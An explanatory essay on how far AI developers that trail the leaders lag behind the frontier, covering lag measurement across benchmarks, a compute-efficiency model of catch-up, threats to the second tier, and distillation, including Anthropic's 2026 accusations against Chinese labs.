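# How AI developers that trail the leaders affect safety

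## Who trails the frontier, and by how much

A few companies build the most capable AI models, and a larger number build models that can do much the same things some months later. The frontier is the highest level of capability that any AI model has reached at a given time. A leader is a developer whose models set the frontier or come within weeks of it. A follower is a developer whose best models consistently reach a level of capability months after the leaders did. Followers together form the second tier, and the lag is the number of months a follower takes to reach a level after a leader does.

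Followers matter for AI safety because most safety measures start with the leaders. A leader can test a model for longer, limit who may use it, or agree to slow down, but if a follower will offer the same capability six months later, the protection lasts roughly six months. Followers also keep two or three firms from having sole control of a powerful technology, which some people consider a safety benefit. How much each effect matters depends on who the followers are and how far behind they are, and that lag is hard to measure.

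### Leaders and followers in late 2026

Three American companies lead: Anthropic (which makes Claude), OpenAI (GPT) and Google (Gemini). *Open models in perpetual catch-up* (Lambert, 2026) calls them the top three American labs, and *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) found that Claude Fable 5.2 ranked first among publicly available models on December 3, 2026. The leading group is not quite fixed, since *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) showed Google behind the best Chinese developers on one widely used index in July 2026.

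The best-known followers are Chinese. DeepSeek made the group famous in January 2025 with its R1 model. Moonshot AI makes the Kimi models, Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) the GLM models and Alibaba the Qwen models, while MiniMax released its M1 in June 2025. None of them leads the others for long. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body that tests AI models, judged in its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) that GLM-5.2 was probably the strongest downloadable model when it came out in June 2026. Moonshot's Kimi K3 overtook it in July. In *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, Gul (2026) contrasts China's dozens of developers, whose rankings keep changing, with three leading American companies. Some of the Chinese developers are far smaller than the leaders. Z.ai had revenue of $105 million in 2025, whereas Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026),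 in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, put Anthropic's annualised revenue above $65 billion by August 2026.

Some American developers also trail the frontier, though two of them are close to being leaders. Meta's *Muse Wonder* (2026) presents the company's October model as a frontier model. Its predecessor, Muse Spark, scored 155.1 in April 2026 on an outside measure, the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research organisation Epoch AI computes from many benchmarks (standard tests for AI models). Claude Opus 4.6 had scored about the same two months earlier. SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, is harder to place. iClarified's *SpaceXAI Launches Grok 4.6, Matching GPT-5.6 Sol on AI Index* (2026) reports that the company's August flagship matched an OpenAI model that was then about five weeks old. SpaceXAI would be a leader if it could stay that close from one release to the next, but a single score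 on a single index cannot show whether it can. Amazon trails more clearly. Its Ergo, the strongest American model that anyone can download, came out in December 2026 about six months behind the frontier.

Europe's main entrant, the French company Mistral, seems to be further behind. The timeline of important downloadable models in *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) runs to August 2026, but its last Mistral entry is from December 2023. In April 2024, Mistral's Mixtral 8x22B scored 121.2 on Epoch's index, below the 126.0 scored by the version of GPT-4 that OpenAI had released thirteen months earlier.

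### Weights, servers and training compute

Training an AI model means adjusting billions of numbers, called parameters or weights, until the model performs well. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough hardware can run the model. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and alter. Lambert distinguishes this from full open source, which also requires the training data and code. Few developers go that far. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the data recipe required by the standard definition of open source.

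The other way to offer a model is to keep the weights on the company's own servers and let customers send requests through an API, a programming interface. The company can then watch for misuse, refuse a request, or withdraw the model. The developer of an open-weight model gives up most of that control on release. Safeguards are the training, filters and monitoring meant to stop a model from causing or assisting harm. CAISI notes that people who host an open-weight model themselves can get around its safeguards, no matter how well those safeguards resist clever prompts.

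The division between leaders and followers only partly matches the one between closed and open weights. OpenAI, a leader, released the weights of gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, while Alibaba and Meta, which trail, offer Qwen 3.6 Plus and Muse Spark only through an API. Nearly every published estimate of the lag compares open models with closed ones, or Chinese models with American ones. The first comparison groups Alibaba's closed models with the leaders' models, and both comparisons do the same with the closed models of Meta and SpaceXAI. This distorts the estimates only slightly as long as a leader has the top closed score, but the estimates give little information about how far behind the followers with closed models are.

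Training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model, roughly indicates the resources behind it. Epoch AI estimates 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP for Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 and 6.6 × 10²⁵ for OpenAI's GPT-5, though it labels the GPT-5 figure speculative. Kimi K2.5 scored 148.2 on Epoch's index in January 2026, against 150.0 for GPT-5 the previous August. If the compute estimates are roughly right, Moonshot came within two points of GPT-5 five months later with about an eleventh of the compute.

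### How to measure a lag

The basic way to measure a follower's lag is to find the earliest leading model that scored at least as high on some test and count the time between the two releases. Raschka did this with an index from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis. Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on November 4, 2026. It scored 337, a level Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 64 days earlier. By December 3 the lag had grown to 93 days because no better open-weight model had come out in the 29 days since. On that date, Amazon's Ergo, released two days earlier, was 177 days behind.

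The lag drops when a follower releases a good model, then grows by a day each day until the next one. Measuring the lag on release day therefore makes the follower look closer than it usually is, and averaging over time gives a longer and probably fairer figure. The release-day figures show no steady trend. Raschka puts the lag at 71 days for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B in 2024, 130 for DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025 and 95 for Kimi K3 in 2026.

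A single benchmark makes a poor measuring stick, because models differ in what they are good at and because easy tests stop telling strong models apart. Evaluators therefore borrow item response theory from the design of school examinations. Each model *i* has an unknown ability θᵢ and each task *j* an unknown difficulty δⱼ, and the chance that the model solves the task is

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ)).

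A computer searches for the model abilities and task difficulties that together best fit all the observed results. CAISI (2026) used this method to evaluate DeepSeek V4 Pro, on a scale where each additional 400 points multiplies a model's odds of solving a task by ten. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1260, so GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task are about fourteen times as high. Epoch's index works similarly but also estimates how sharply each benchmark separates models of nearly equal ability.

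Even on a common scale, measures of the lag are somewhat imprecise because leaders advance in jumps. Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 on Epoch's index in April 2026, between the scores of GPT-5 in August 2025 (150.0) and Google's Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025 (153.5). Its lag was more than eight months if measured from GPT-5 and five months if measured from Gemini 3 Pro.

To estimate how far open-weight models trail the frontier, Epoch AI took the best one available on each day from January 1 to May 28, 2026, and looked for the most recent date on which the frontier model was not significantly better. It resampled its benchmark results many times, recomputed the scores, and treated the open-weight model as having caught up with a frontier model if it scored higher in at least 5 percent of the resamples. The average lag was four months. The average score gap was 8 points (90 percent interval 7 to 11),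 about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

The 5 percent rule favors the follower. When Epoch instead required the open-weight model's best-estimate score to be strictly higher, the lag rose from four months to six. That two-month difference is larger than the change since October 2025, when Epoch had found an average lag of three months for the period from January 2023. The second tier may have fallen slightly further behind in early 2026, but a one-month difference between an average over nearly three years and one over five months is weak evidence of that.

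### Why private tests show a longer lag

Another comparison, across 17 benchmarks, found lags up to twice as long. It set score thresholds on each benchmark, usually five percentage points apart, and measured the time between the first closed model crossing each threshold and the first open model doing so. For instance, OpenAI's o1-preview crossed several thresholds in September 2024 and DeepSeek-R1 crossed the same ones in January 2025, a lag of 4.3 months. Across about 110 such crossings, the lag was 4 to 6 months on the nine benchmarks with public questions and 8 to 10 months on the eight with private questions.

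CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro also found that the measured lag depends on the choice of benchmarks. The model looked about as capable as two-month-old leading models on the benchmarks that DeepSeek chose to report, but it performed like GPT-5, which was eight months old, on CAISI's own suite. That suite included non-public tests, and CAISI had fixed it in advance. CAISI is a US government agency with an obvious interest in the comparison, but fixing the suite in advance guards against picking unflattering tests after the fact.

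The usual explanation is that developers train towards public tests. The questions may leak into the training data, or a team may keep adjusting its model until its score on a well-known benchmark goes up. Epoch AI suspects that open-weight developers do more of this than the leaders. The leaders have some reason to do less, since they have more paying customers, whose complaints show them where a model fails in use. CAISI's results for GLM-5.2 fit this explanation, though they also point to something else. The table compares GLM-5.2's percentage scores with those of GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026.

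| Test | Questions | GLM-5.2 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OTIS AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | public | 98.6 | 100.0 | 99.5 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | public | 91.4 | 95.5 | 92.9 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (repairing software) | public | 75.3 | 81.0 | 89.6 |
| PortBench (rewriting programs in another language) | private | 41.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 |

Top scores on the mathematics test are already close to the maximum, so it could not show a gap even if one existed. Some of the difference between public and private test results therefore comes from comparing old, easy tests with new, hard ones. A public test can show a wide gap if it is hard enough. On ExploitBench, which tests the ability to attack software, CAISI measured 21 percent for GLM-5.2 and 57 percent for Mythos Preview. Cloutier and colleagues similarly call every benchmark the product of a particular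 era and warn against using one fixed set to compare models across years.

The estimate of 8 to 10 months may also be too long. People who run private tests often rent open-weight models from outside hosting companies to keep their questions from the developer, and a badly configured host can make a model look worse than it is. Some of the private tests were also not fully private. OpenAI had access to part of the FrontierMath benchmark, and the ARC tests passed through companies' servers, so any leak would have helped the closed models. The comparison also required judgement calls about which crossings to count, and an AI model made most of these calls under human review. Given all this, six to eight months seems a reasonable estimate of the lag on unfamiliar work. CAISI's overall estimate for GLM-5.2 was about six months, and Lambert, who builds open models, thinks the gap in the years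 ahead is most likely to be six to nine months.

### One model, several lags

Kimi K3's measured lag behind the frontier depends heavily on the index used. scaling01 found it only 1.2 to 1.6 months behind on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, but it was 4.4 to 5.3 months behind on a preliminary version of Epoch's index. Kimi K3 is good at agent tasks and fairly short coding problems, which make up 58 percent of the Artificial Analysis index. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, it was still behind GPT-5.2 Pro, which was then seven months old.

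Observers drew different conclusions from this. Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S* cites Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, in whose view Kimi K3 overturned the conventional wisdom of a six-to-eight-month lag. The blogger thezvi, in *On Kimi K3*, put the lag at no less than four months and guessed six. The longer estimates seem better founded to me for general ability, if that includes mathematics and long, unfamiliar tasks. For everyday coding, the shorter ones may be more accurate.

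China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) puts the gap at about 3 percent of performance. This doesn't tell us the lag in time, because 3 percent near the top of a bounded index may represent a week's progress or half a year's. Mozilla, which campaigns for open-source AI, offers a more useful conversion, based on the length of tasks (in human working time) that models can complete with a 50 percent success rate. It found that open models lag closed ones by about 4.4 months. Since the closed models' task length doubles every 5.5 months, they can complete tasks about 1.7 times as long.

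Newer estimates mostly concern particular skills. The running list in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes a September 2026 estimate of a lag of about seven months in visual reasoning about furniture assembly. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry estimates the lag in hacking and cyber defence at six to seven months as of October.

### Looking back and looking forward

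All these figures measure the backward-looking lag, which is the age of the leading model that a follower has just matched. People who ask about the lag often want to know the forward-looking lag, which is how long a follower will need to match today's best model. Let F(t) be the frontier score at time t and G(t) the best follower's score. The backward-looking lag b solves F(t − b) = G(t), and the forward-looking lag f solves G(t + f) = F(t). If both sides improve at the same steady pace, b and f are equal. If the leaders have been improving faster than the follower will, f is longer.

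In May, Epoch found a gap of 8 points. By scaling01's trend lines, Anthropic was gaining 25 points a year and Moonshot 13.8, so Anthropic would cover 8 points in just under four months and Moonshot in seven. A lag measured in months can shrink while the difference in ability stays the same or grows, which is also what thezvi meant by "the months are denser now".

For Kimi K3, scaling01 projected that Moonshot would match Mythos Preview around December 23, 2026, with a 90 percent range from early November to late February. The December date is between eight and nine months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Moonshot may have done so near the early end of that range, because Kimi K3.1 Pro scored above Claude Fable 5 in November, and Fable 5 is within about a point of Mythos Preview on Epoch's scale. But the November score comes from an Artificial Analysis index, and Kimi K3 had looked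 much better on that firm's main index than on Epoch's.

Extrapolating a trend in the lag itself is even riskier. In June 2026, Dborin fitted a straight line to the shrinking lag on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index and projected that it would reach zero on December 3 (*A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026*, 2026). Dborin did not take the date very seriously, because the average lag across 18 separate benchmarks had stayed flat at just under five months. On December 3, Raschka measured a lag of 93 days on Artificial Analysis's newer index.

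### What unreleased models hide

Lags measured from public release dates can understate how far behind a developer is, because leaders use their models before releasing them. Anthropic's staff had access to Mythos Preview from February 24, 2026, six weeks before it was announced. The first publicly available model of about the same strength was Fable 5, released on June 9. Amazon's Ergo matched Fable 5 on December 1, 175 days after Fable 5's release and 280 days, or about nine months, after Anthropic's staff got access to Mythos Preview. The 280-day figure is an upper estimate, since scaling01 cautions that the model in use in February may not have been identical to the one Anthropic later described.

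Epoch AI gives two reasons why its figure for the lag may be too low, one of which is that leading companies sometimes hold back their best models for safety or commercial advantage. But followers have unreleased models too, and Amazon's engineers were presumably using Ergo for some time before December 1. The public record therefore understates the lag only by however much longer leaders wait to release their models than followers do. scaling01 guesses that more thorough safety testing in the United States adds perhaps a month compared with Chinese developers, but followers seldom publish the dates needed to check this.

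## Why followers stay close without overtaking

Followers stayed within months of the leaders from 2023 to 2026 even though the leaders spent far more. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai combined. Followers have kept up despite such gaps because the cost of reaching a given level of capability falls very fast. The same fall in cost also helps the leaders, so followers have not overtaken them.

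### The access effect and the performance effect

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, put this into a simple model. A developer invests i dollars in training. Hardware turns the money into a number of operations, f_h(i), and algorithms turn the operations into performance, p:

p = f_a(f_h(i)).

Both functions improve over time. Chips do more operations per dollar, and better algorithms need fewer operations for the same result.

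The cost of reaching a given level of performance can fall quickly. In 2017 it cost over $1,000 to train a program to correctly classify 93 percent of the pictures in ImageNet, a standard test set for image recognition. In 2021 it cost $5. Pilz and colleagues cite estimates that the number of operations a dollar buys doubled about every two years and that the number needed for this accuracy halved every nine months. Over four years, chips would then cut the cost by a factor of 4 and algorithms by a factor of 40. Together they give a 160-fold fall, not far from the actual 200-fold fall.

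Falling costs have two effects. The access effect is that more developers can afford a given level of performance. The performance effect is that a given amount of money buys more performance. The distinction comes from *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency* (Tucker, Anderljung and Dafoe, 2020), which applied it to training data rather than compute.

Suppose capability X requires a certain level of performance, and three developers have large, medium and small budgets that never change. As efficiency improves, the large spender reaches X first, then the medium one, then the small one. By the time the small spender has X, the large one has moved on to capabilities that nobody else can afford. Tucker and colleagues point out that efficiency gains leave the developers in the same order as long as they all have the same algorithms.

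One exception occurs on tasks with a performance ceiling. Programs that read handwritten digits passed 99 percent accuracy in the early 2000s, so further investment barely improves a leader's performance there, while the access effect continues to bring others up to the same level. A follower can catch up on such tasks while remaining well behind on harder ones.

Winner-takes-all effects may let a company that was first with a good model keep most of the market after its model has stopped being better. The company can build the model into products that customers find hard to leave, or use its early profits to cut its costs. These advantages protect its income more than its technical lead, though that income pays for the next model.

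Released weights violate the model's assumption that a developer has only the capabilities it can afford to train. When Meta released the weights of Llama 2 in July 2023, anyone could get its capabilities without paying to train it or waiting for training to get cheaper. Anyone who stole a leader's weights would benefit similarly.

### How long the lag should be

With a few more assumptions, the model gives a lag in months. Let efficiency improve by a factor e each year (e is not the base of natural logarithms here). Let every developer's compute grow by a factor g each year, and let the follower have 1/k of the leader's compute. Each developer's effective compute, meaning operations multiplied by efficiency, then grows by a factor e·g each year. The follower reaches the leader's present level when that growth has made up the factor k. If this takes L years, (e·g)^L = k, and so

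L = ln k / ln(e·g).

The hardest of these numbers to pin down is e. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated it by placing 179 models on one capability scale, using the method behind Epoch's index. They assumed that a model's capability C depends on its training compute F as

C = s·ln F + b,

where s measures how much extra compute helps and b measures the quality of the algorithms. To find s, they compared large and small models within three generations of Meta's Llama, since models in one generation share a training recipe. The average was 0.168. They then calculated b for the other models and found that it rose by 0.297 a year at the frontier. A developer could therefore reach the same capability with exp(0.297/0.168), or about six, times less compute each year.

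The sixfold figure is quite uncertain. The first two Llama generations imply yearly gains of about fivefold and fourfold, while Llama 3.1 implies a twentyfold gain, which Ho and colleagues could not explain. Their full range is 1 to 50. An earlier estimate, cited in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), was about threefold.

The two useful values of g are 1, which means nobody's compute grows, and 4, which means compute doubles every six months, as Pilz and colleagues report it has for the largest training runs since 2010. The table gives the lag in months.

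| Yearly efficiency gain (e) | k = 3.5, g = 1 | k = 3.5, g = 4 | k = 10, g = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | never catches up | 10.8 | 19.9 |
| 3 | 13.7 | 6.0 | 11.1 |
| 6 | 8.4 | 4.7 | 8.7 |
| 50 | 3.8 | 2.8 | 5.2 |

The lag depends on the logarithm of k, so even a large advantage in compute puts the leader only a short time ahead. With e = 6 and g = 4, doubling the leader's advantage adds only 2.6 months to the lag. Faster growth for everyone shortens the lag but doesn't bring the follower closer in capability, because the follower still has 1/k of the leader's effective compute.

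On the central estimates, a tenfold compute gap gives a lag of 8.7 months, slightly longer than the six to eight months that seems reasonable for unfamiliar work. This rough match is only weak evidence for the model, because other plausible values of e would give lags anywhere from five to twenty months.

The main assumption is that both developers use the same algorithms. If the follower gets each improvement d years late, the lag becomes (ln k + d·ln e) / ln(e·g). When e = 6 and g = 4, a six-month delay would add 3.4 months to the lag. If the follower could instead get three times as much from each operation by borrowing from the leader, a tenfold disadvantage would shrink to 3.3-fold, and the lag would fall from 8.7 months to 4.5.

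The formula also assumes that an improvement helps equally at every scale, but Epoch AI notes that some do not. The Transformer, the design underlying today's language models, saves a larger share of compute in large training runs than in small ones, which favors the leader.

Compute also explains the position of individual companies less well than the formula implies, since a company may trail because it lacks skill or started late. If compute were all that mattered, the lags that Raschka measured in December would mean that Moonshot had nearly half of the leader's compute and Amazon only about a fifth. But Amazon runs one of the world's largest cloud computing businesses and designs its own AI chips, so a hardware shortage probably doesn't explain its longer lag. Epoch AI similarly suspects that the company that is now SpaceXAI used compute inefficiently for Grok 3 and Grok 4.

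### Homegrown and leader-derived gains

Followers make progress partly by their own means and partly by drawing on the leaders. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) divide Chinese models' capabilities into homegrown and US-derived. Homegrown capabilities come from domestic compute, talent and data. US-derived capabilities come from smuggled chips, espionage, returning researchers, purchased training tasks, the use of American models in research, and distillation, which means training a model on another model's outputs. The same division works for followers elsewhere if "US-derived" becomes "leader-derived" and that category also includes published research and released weights. The division matters because some leader-derived sources would yield less if the leaders slowed down.

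A source of progress narrows the gap only if it helps followers more than leaders. Epoch AI considered whether the main sources do this and was doubtful about most of them.

A follower could pass the frontier only through its own research, since copying a leader's methods or outputs mainly helps it catch up. Scarce compute pushes followers to find more efficient methods, and smaller training runs make untested methods less risky to try. DeepSeek, for example, has produced several widely admired efficiency techniques. But developers have to test new algorithms with experiments, and the leaders can run many more. The leaders also pay better. Epoch AI found that early-career researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn around twice as much as those at DeepSeek, after adjusting for the cost of living. OpenAI and Google, rather than any follower, developed modern Transformer-based language models,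 scaling laws (the regular relationship between compute and performance) and reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

Followers can copy such breakthroughs fairly quickly, because knowing that something is possible removes much of the work. After OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, several other developers had their own within months, some using several times less training compute. Earlier, within seven months of AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, a small academic team had built a rival from a few public details of the design. The rival scored 80 percent on a measure of accuracy, compared with 90 percent for AlphaFold 2.

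But copying takes time. Even a follower that understood a new method on the day of its release would need perhaps three months to train a model with it, and the leader would keep improving in the meantime. Followers also have to find out which details matter. MiniMax and Z.ai still use much more compute on experiments than on final training runs, which suggests that they have to do most of the research themselves, even with knowledge leaking from the leaders.

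Leaders also learn from followers. A follower that publishes its methods and weights shares what it has learned with the leaders, and researchers move in both directions. Hsiao (2026) reports in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* that prominent American developers have built products on Chinese open models. This openness is one reason followers rarely keep a technical advantage for long.

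Epoch AI thinks distillation is the only factor that clearly favors followers, because a leader has no stronger model to learn from. Its rough guess is that distillation cuts the compute a follower needs severalfold, though probably not tenfold. Distillation can therefore partly substitute for chips. *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (AsiaOne, 2026) presents a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents, which found increasingly sophisticated uses of American models' output as China tries to offset tighter limits on chips.

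### What could end the second tier

**Rising costs.** Training GPT-3 cost about $4.6 million in 2020, and GPT-4 reportedly cost up to $100 million three years later. Leaders will soon have data centers that each cost tens of billions of dollars. As costs rise, a follower's compute may stop keeping pace with the leader's, which would increase k. With e = 6 and the leader's compute growing fourfold a year, a follower whose compute grew threefold would fall behind by about one more month each year. If its compute stopped growing, it would fall behind gradually but faster, by about five months a year, or roughly two years over five years.

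The capability gap between leaders and followers seems to have been fairly stable so far. Epoch AI attributes this to the overall compute gap, which it weakly guesses has not changed much. Final training runs may also be less of a barrier than people assume. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) relays a disclosure by Anthropic that most of its 2026 models took no more than 10²⁶ operations to train, though a reply to the post points out that the largest models may have used more. Most of the leaders' compute spending goes on experiments, and a follower that copies well can skip some of those. A follower can also stop trying to stay near the frontier and sell cheaper models instead, in which case the second tier would survive as a business while its lag grew.

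Leading AI developers have become more secretive about their work. OpenAI described the architecture, data and algorithms of GPT-2 in 2019 but published almost nothing of the kind about GPT-4 in 2023. Pilz and colleagues thought that by then efficiency improvements spread mainly when employees changed companies. Secrecy has since extended to safety research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) records that Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR, a nonprofit evaluator, had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to protect information that "could accelerate other AI developers".

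OpenAI and Anthropic recently made exceptions by publishing curves of their models' pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text before later training. Kaplan (2026) remarks in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that companies rarely share such data. But the curves show followers how much the leaders have improved and very little about how they did it. A leader could hurt followers more by withholding its best models from the public, since that would also cut off distillation, but it would lose the revenue from selling them.

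**Chip controls.** American export controls restrict China's access to advanced AI chips, and China lags in making its own. Epoch AI therefore thought in April 2026 that the gap between American and Chinese AI was unlikely to narrow much in the following two or three years. It was unsure about later years, because China may catch up in chipmaking, and Chinese developers can meanwhile smuggle chips or rent them through cloud services. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, writes that chip controls and a crackdown on distillation could together extend the lag to as much as nine months. That would still leave China's developers in the second tier. The controls don't restrict Amazon, Meta or Mistral, so even very effective controls would mostly change which developers are followers rather than eliminate followers.

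AI that speeds up the leader's own research could hurt followers most, because it would make the leader's algorithms improve faster than theirs. METR studied this effect at Anthropic for eleven weeks. It found that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the acceleration to AI assistance (Lorica 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). The baseline was March 2024 to October 2025 (Mowshowitz 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*).

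If a leader advanced twice as fast as a follower, the follower would fall another six months behind every year, measured by the age of the newest leading model it could match. The mid-2026 trend lines for Anthropic and Moonshot on Epoch's index were near that ratio. But METR's estimate of the ratio ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the benchmarks used, and it drops to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. Jean-Stanislas Denain of Epoch AI, interviewed in *Debating RSI, the US-China Gap, and Jaggedness with JS Denain* (Lambert, 2026), did not consider the leaders' published data strong evidence that a self-sustaining acceleration was imminent.

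Followers can also use AI in their research, including the leaders' public models, but they lack early access to the leaders' newest models and the compute to run as many copies. A leader's advantage from AI-assisted research therefore depends on how much better its internal models are than the ones it sells, and on how much of the research needs large amounts of compute. The lags measured up to December 2026 do not yet show followers falling further behind, but any such change would appear in the measurements late, because a model released in December reflects research done months earlier.

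## Distillation: learning from a leader's outputs

In distillation, a student model learns from the outputs of a teacher, usually a stronger model. Of all the sources of progress, it most clearly favours followers. Leaders also routinely distil their own models, mostly to make smaller and cheaper versions for customers. Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a brief from an industry body, therefore separates authorised distillation from adversarial distillation, which uses the same technique without the agreement of the teacher's owner.

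### From probabilities to sampled answers

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability and then picks one. In the original form of distillation the student learns from all of these probabilities. Suppose the teacher gives three possible next words probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, while the student gives them 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The standard measure of the mismatch is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence,

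KL(p‖q) = Σ p(y) ln [p(y) / q(y)],

where p is the teacher's distribution and q the student's. Here it is 0.085, and it would be zero if the two agreed. Training changes the student's parameters to bring it down. Developers often combine this with ordinary training on reference answers, as Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment*, did:

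L = (1 − α)·L_CE + α·L_KD.

L_KD is the KL divergence. L_CE is −ln q(y), which is large when the student assigns a low probability to the reference answer y. α is 0.5, which gives the two terms equal weight.

A follower usually can't do this with a leader's model. As Lambert points out in an article for Interconnects, *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, companies that sell access through an API don't reveal the information it requires. The follower can only collect answers and train the student to find them likely. The goal is still mathematically the same, because the average loss over answers sampled from the teacher is

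E[−ln q(y)] = H(p) + KL(p‖q),

and H(p), the randomness of the teacher's own answers, does not depend on the student. Lowering the loss therefore lowers the KL divergence. But the follower needs many sampled answers to learn what the full list of probabilities would have shown at once.

A student model learns more from a leader's answers when they come with the reasoning behind them. *The Distillation Game* (2026) tested this on a Llama model with three billion parameters, using GPT-5.4 mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash as teachers. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the student scored 0.8 percent before training, 3.4 percent after training on questions and answers alone, and 52 to 55 percent after training on the teachers' reasoning. The starting score was so low that part of the gain may have come from learning how to set out an answer. Reasoning helped much less on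 MATH, a harder set, where the student scored 11.3 percent with answers alone and 12.1 to 16.3 percent with reasoning. Leaders now hide or summarise their models' reasoning, and followers have worked hard to obtain it.

A follower can also use the leader's model as a grader. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, a grader scores the attempts, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. A program can grade a sum or a piece of code, but grading a research report takes judgement, which a strong model can supply by applying a list of criteria. The follower's model then learns from its own attempts rather than the leader's. This saves only some of the compute, because the follower still has to generate the attempts, and Lambert notes that generation uses most of the compute in reinforcement learning.

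Followers outside China also distil. When a lawyer asked Elon Musk in court whether xAI, now SpaceXAI, had distilled technology from OpenAI, he answered "Partly," as Lambert reports in Interconnects' *The distillation panic*. Nvidia trained its Nemotron models largely on the outputs of Chinese open-weight models. The leaders' terms of service generally forbid customers to use model outputs to build competing models, but the leaders rarely enforced this until 2026.

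### The accusations of 2026

On February 23, 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* accused three Chinese companies of collecting over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, so the companies went through resellers. Anthropic attributed about 150,000 exchanges to DeepSeek, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 13 million to MiniMax. DeepSeek's requests included grading tasks and prompts for Claude to write out the reasoning behind finished answers. Moonshot and MiniMax focused on coding and using software tools.

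Anthropic detected MiniMax's distillation campaign while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours. A follower can evidently start collecting data from a new leading model almost at once, so most of the follower's lag must come from what it does afterwards.

If an exchange contains 2,000 tokens on average, 16 million exchanges come to 32 billion tokens. That is about 0.2 percent of the 14.8 trillion tokens DeepSeek used to pretrain its V3 model, but it's a lot for post-training, the later stages that turn a pretrained model into a useful assistant. OpenThoughts 3, a large public set of reasoning examples from 2025, has about 10 billion tokens according to RLHF Book's *Lecture 7*, and Lambert's team used 20 billion for one stage of training its Olmo 3 model. The 2,000-token assumption may be far too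 low for coding sessions. Lambert assumed 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, which gives 150 to 400 billion tokens for Moonshot and MiniMax together. DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges were too few to matter much under either assumption.

The numbers grew quickly. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) accused seven Chinese developers, including the original three. It gave no new total for MiniMax and no total for SenseTime, the seventh company.

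| Developer | Exchanges, February account | Exchanges, September account |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | not accused | 151 million, May to July |
| Moonshot | 3.4 million | 23 million, May to July |
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 12.1 million in 14 days |
| Z.ai | not accused | 3.4 million in 17 days |
| Xiaomi | not accused | 400,000 in 20 days |
| MiniMax | 13 million | no total |

DeepSeek's use of Claude over two weeks in July was about 80 times its February total, so Lambert's remark that this use was negligible no longer holds. According to Anthropic, Moonshot and DeepSeek passed some of their own customers' requests to Claude, showed them Claude's answers, and saved exchanges for training. Some of those requests contained passwords and confidential documents. SenseTime bought transcripts from data vendors.

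None of the three companies had responded publicly or to the media when TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation* covered the February accusation. *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (Martindale, 2026) reported that in September China warned of "countermeasures" if the United States tried to constrain Chinese AI models.

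Anthropic competes with every company it accused, and it campaigns for export controls on chips, citing distillation as a reason to keep them. Outsiders can't inspect the account records behind its figures. Even though the think tank SCSP wants to protect America's lead, it calls the counts unverified allegations in *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*. Many people also found it hard to sympathise with Anthropic. *Anthropic claims 3 Chinese companies ripped it off* (Lichtenberg, 2026) recalls that Anthropic had paid $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors whose books it had allegedly downloaded from pirate libraries.

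Still, the central accusation is probably true, though the exact counts are less certain. Lawfare notes that Google and OpenAI made similar complaints in February, and Anthropic's account is specific enough that the accused companies could rebut it in detail if it were false.

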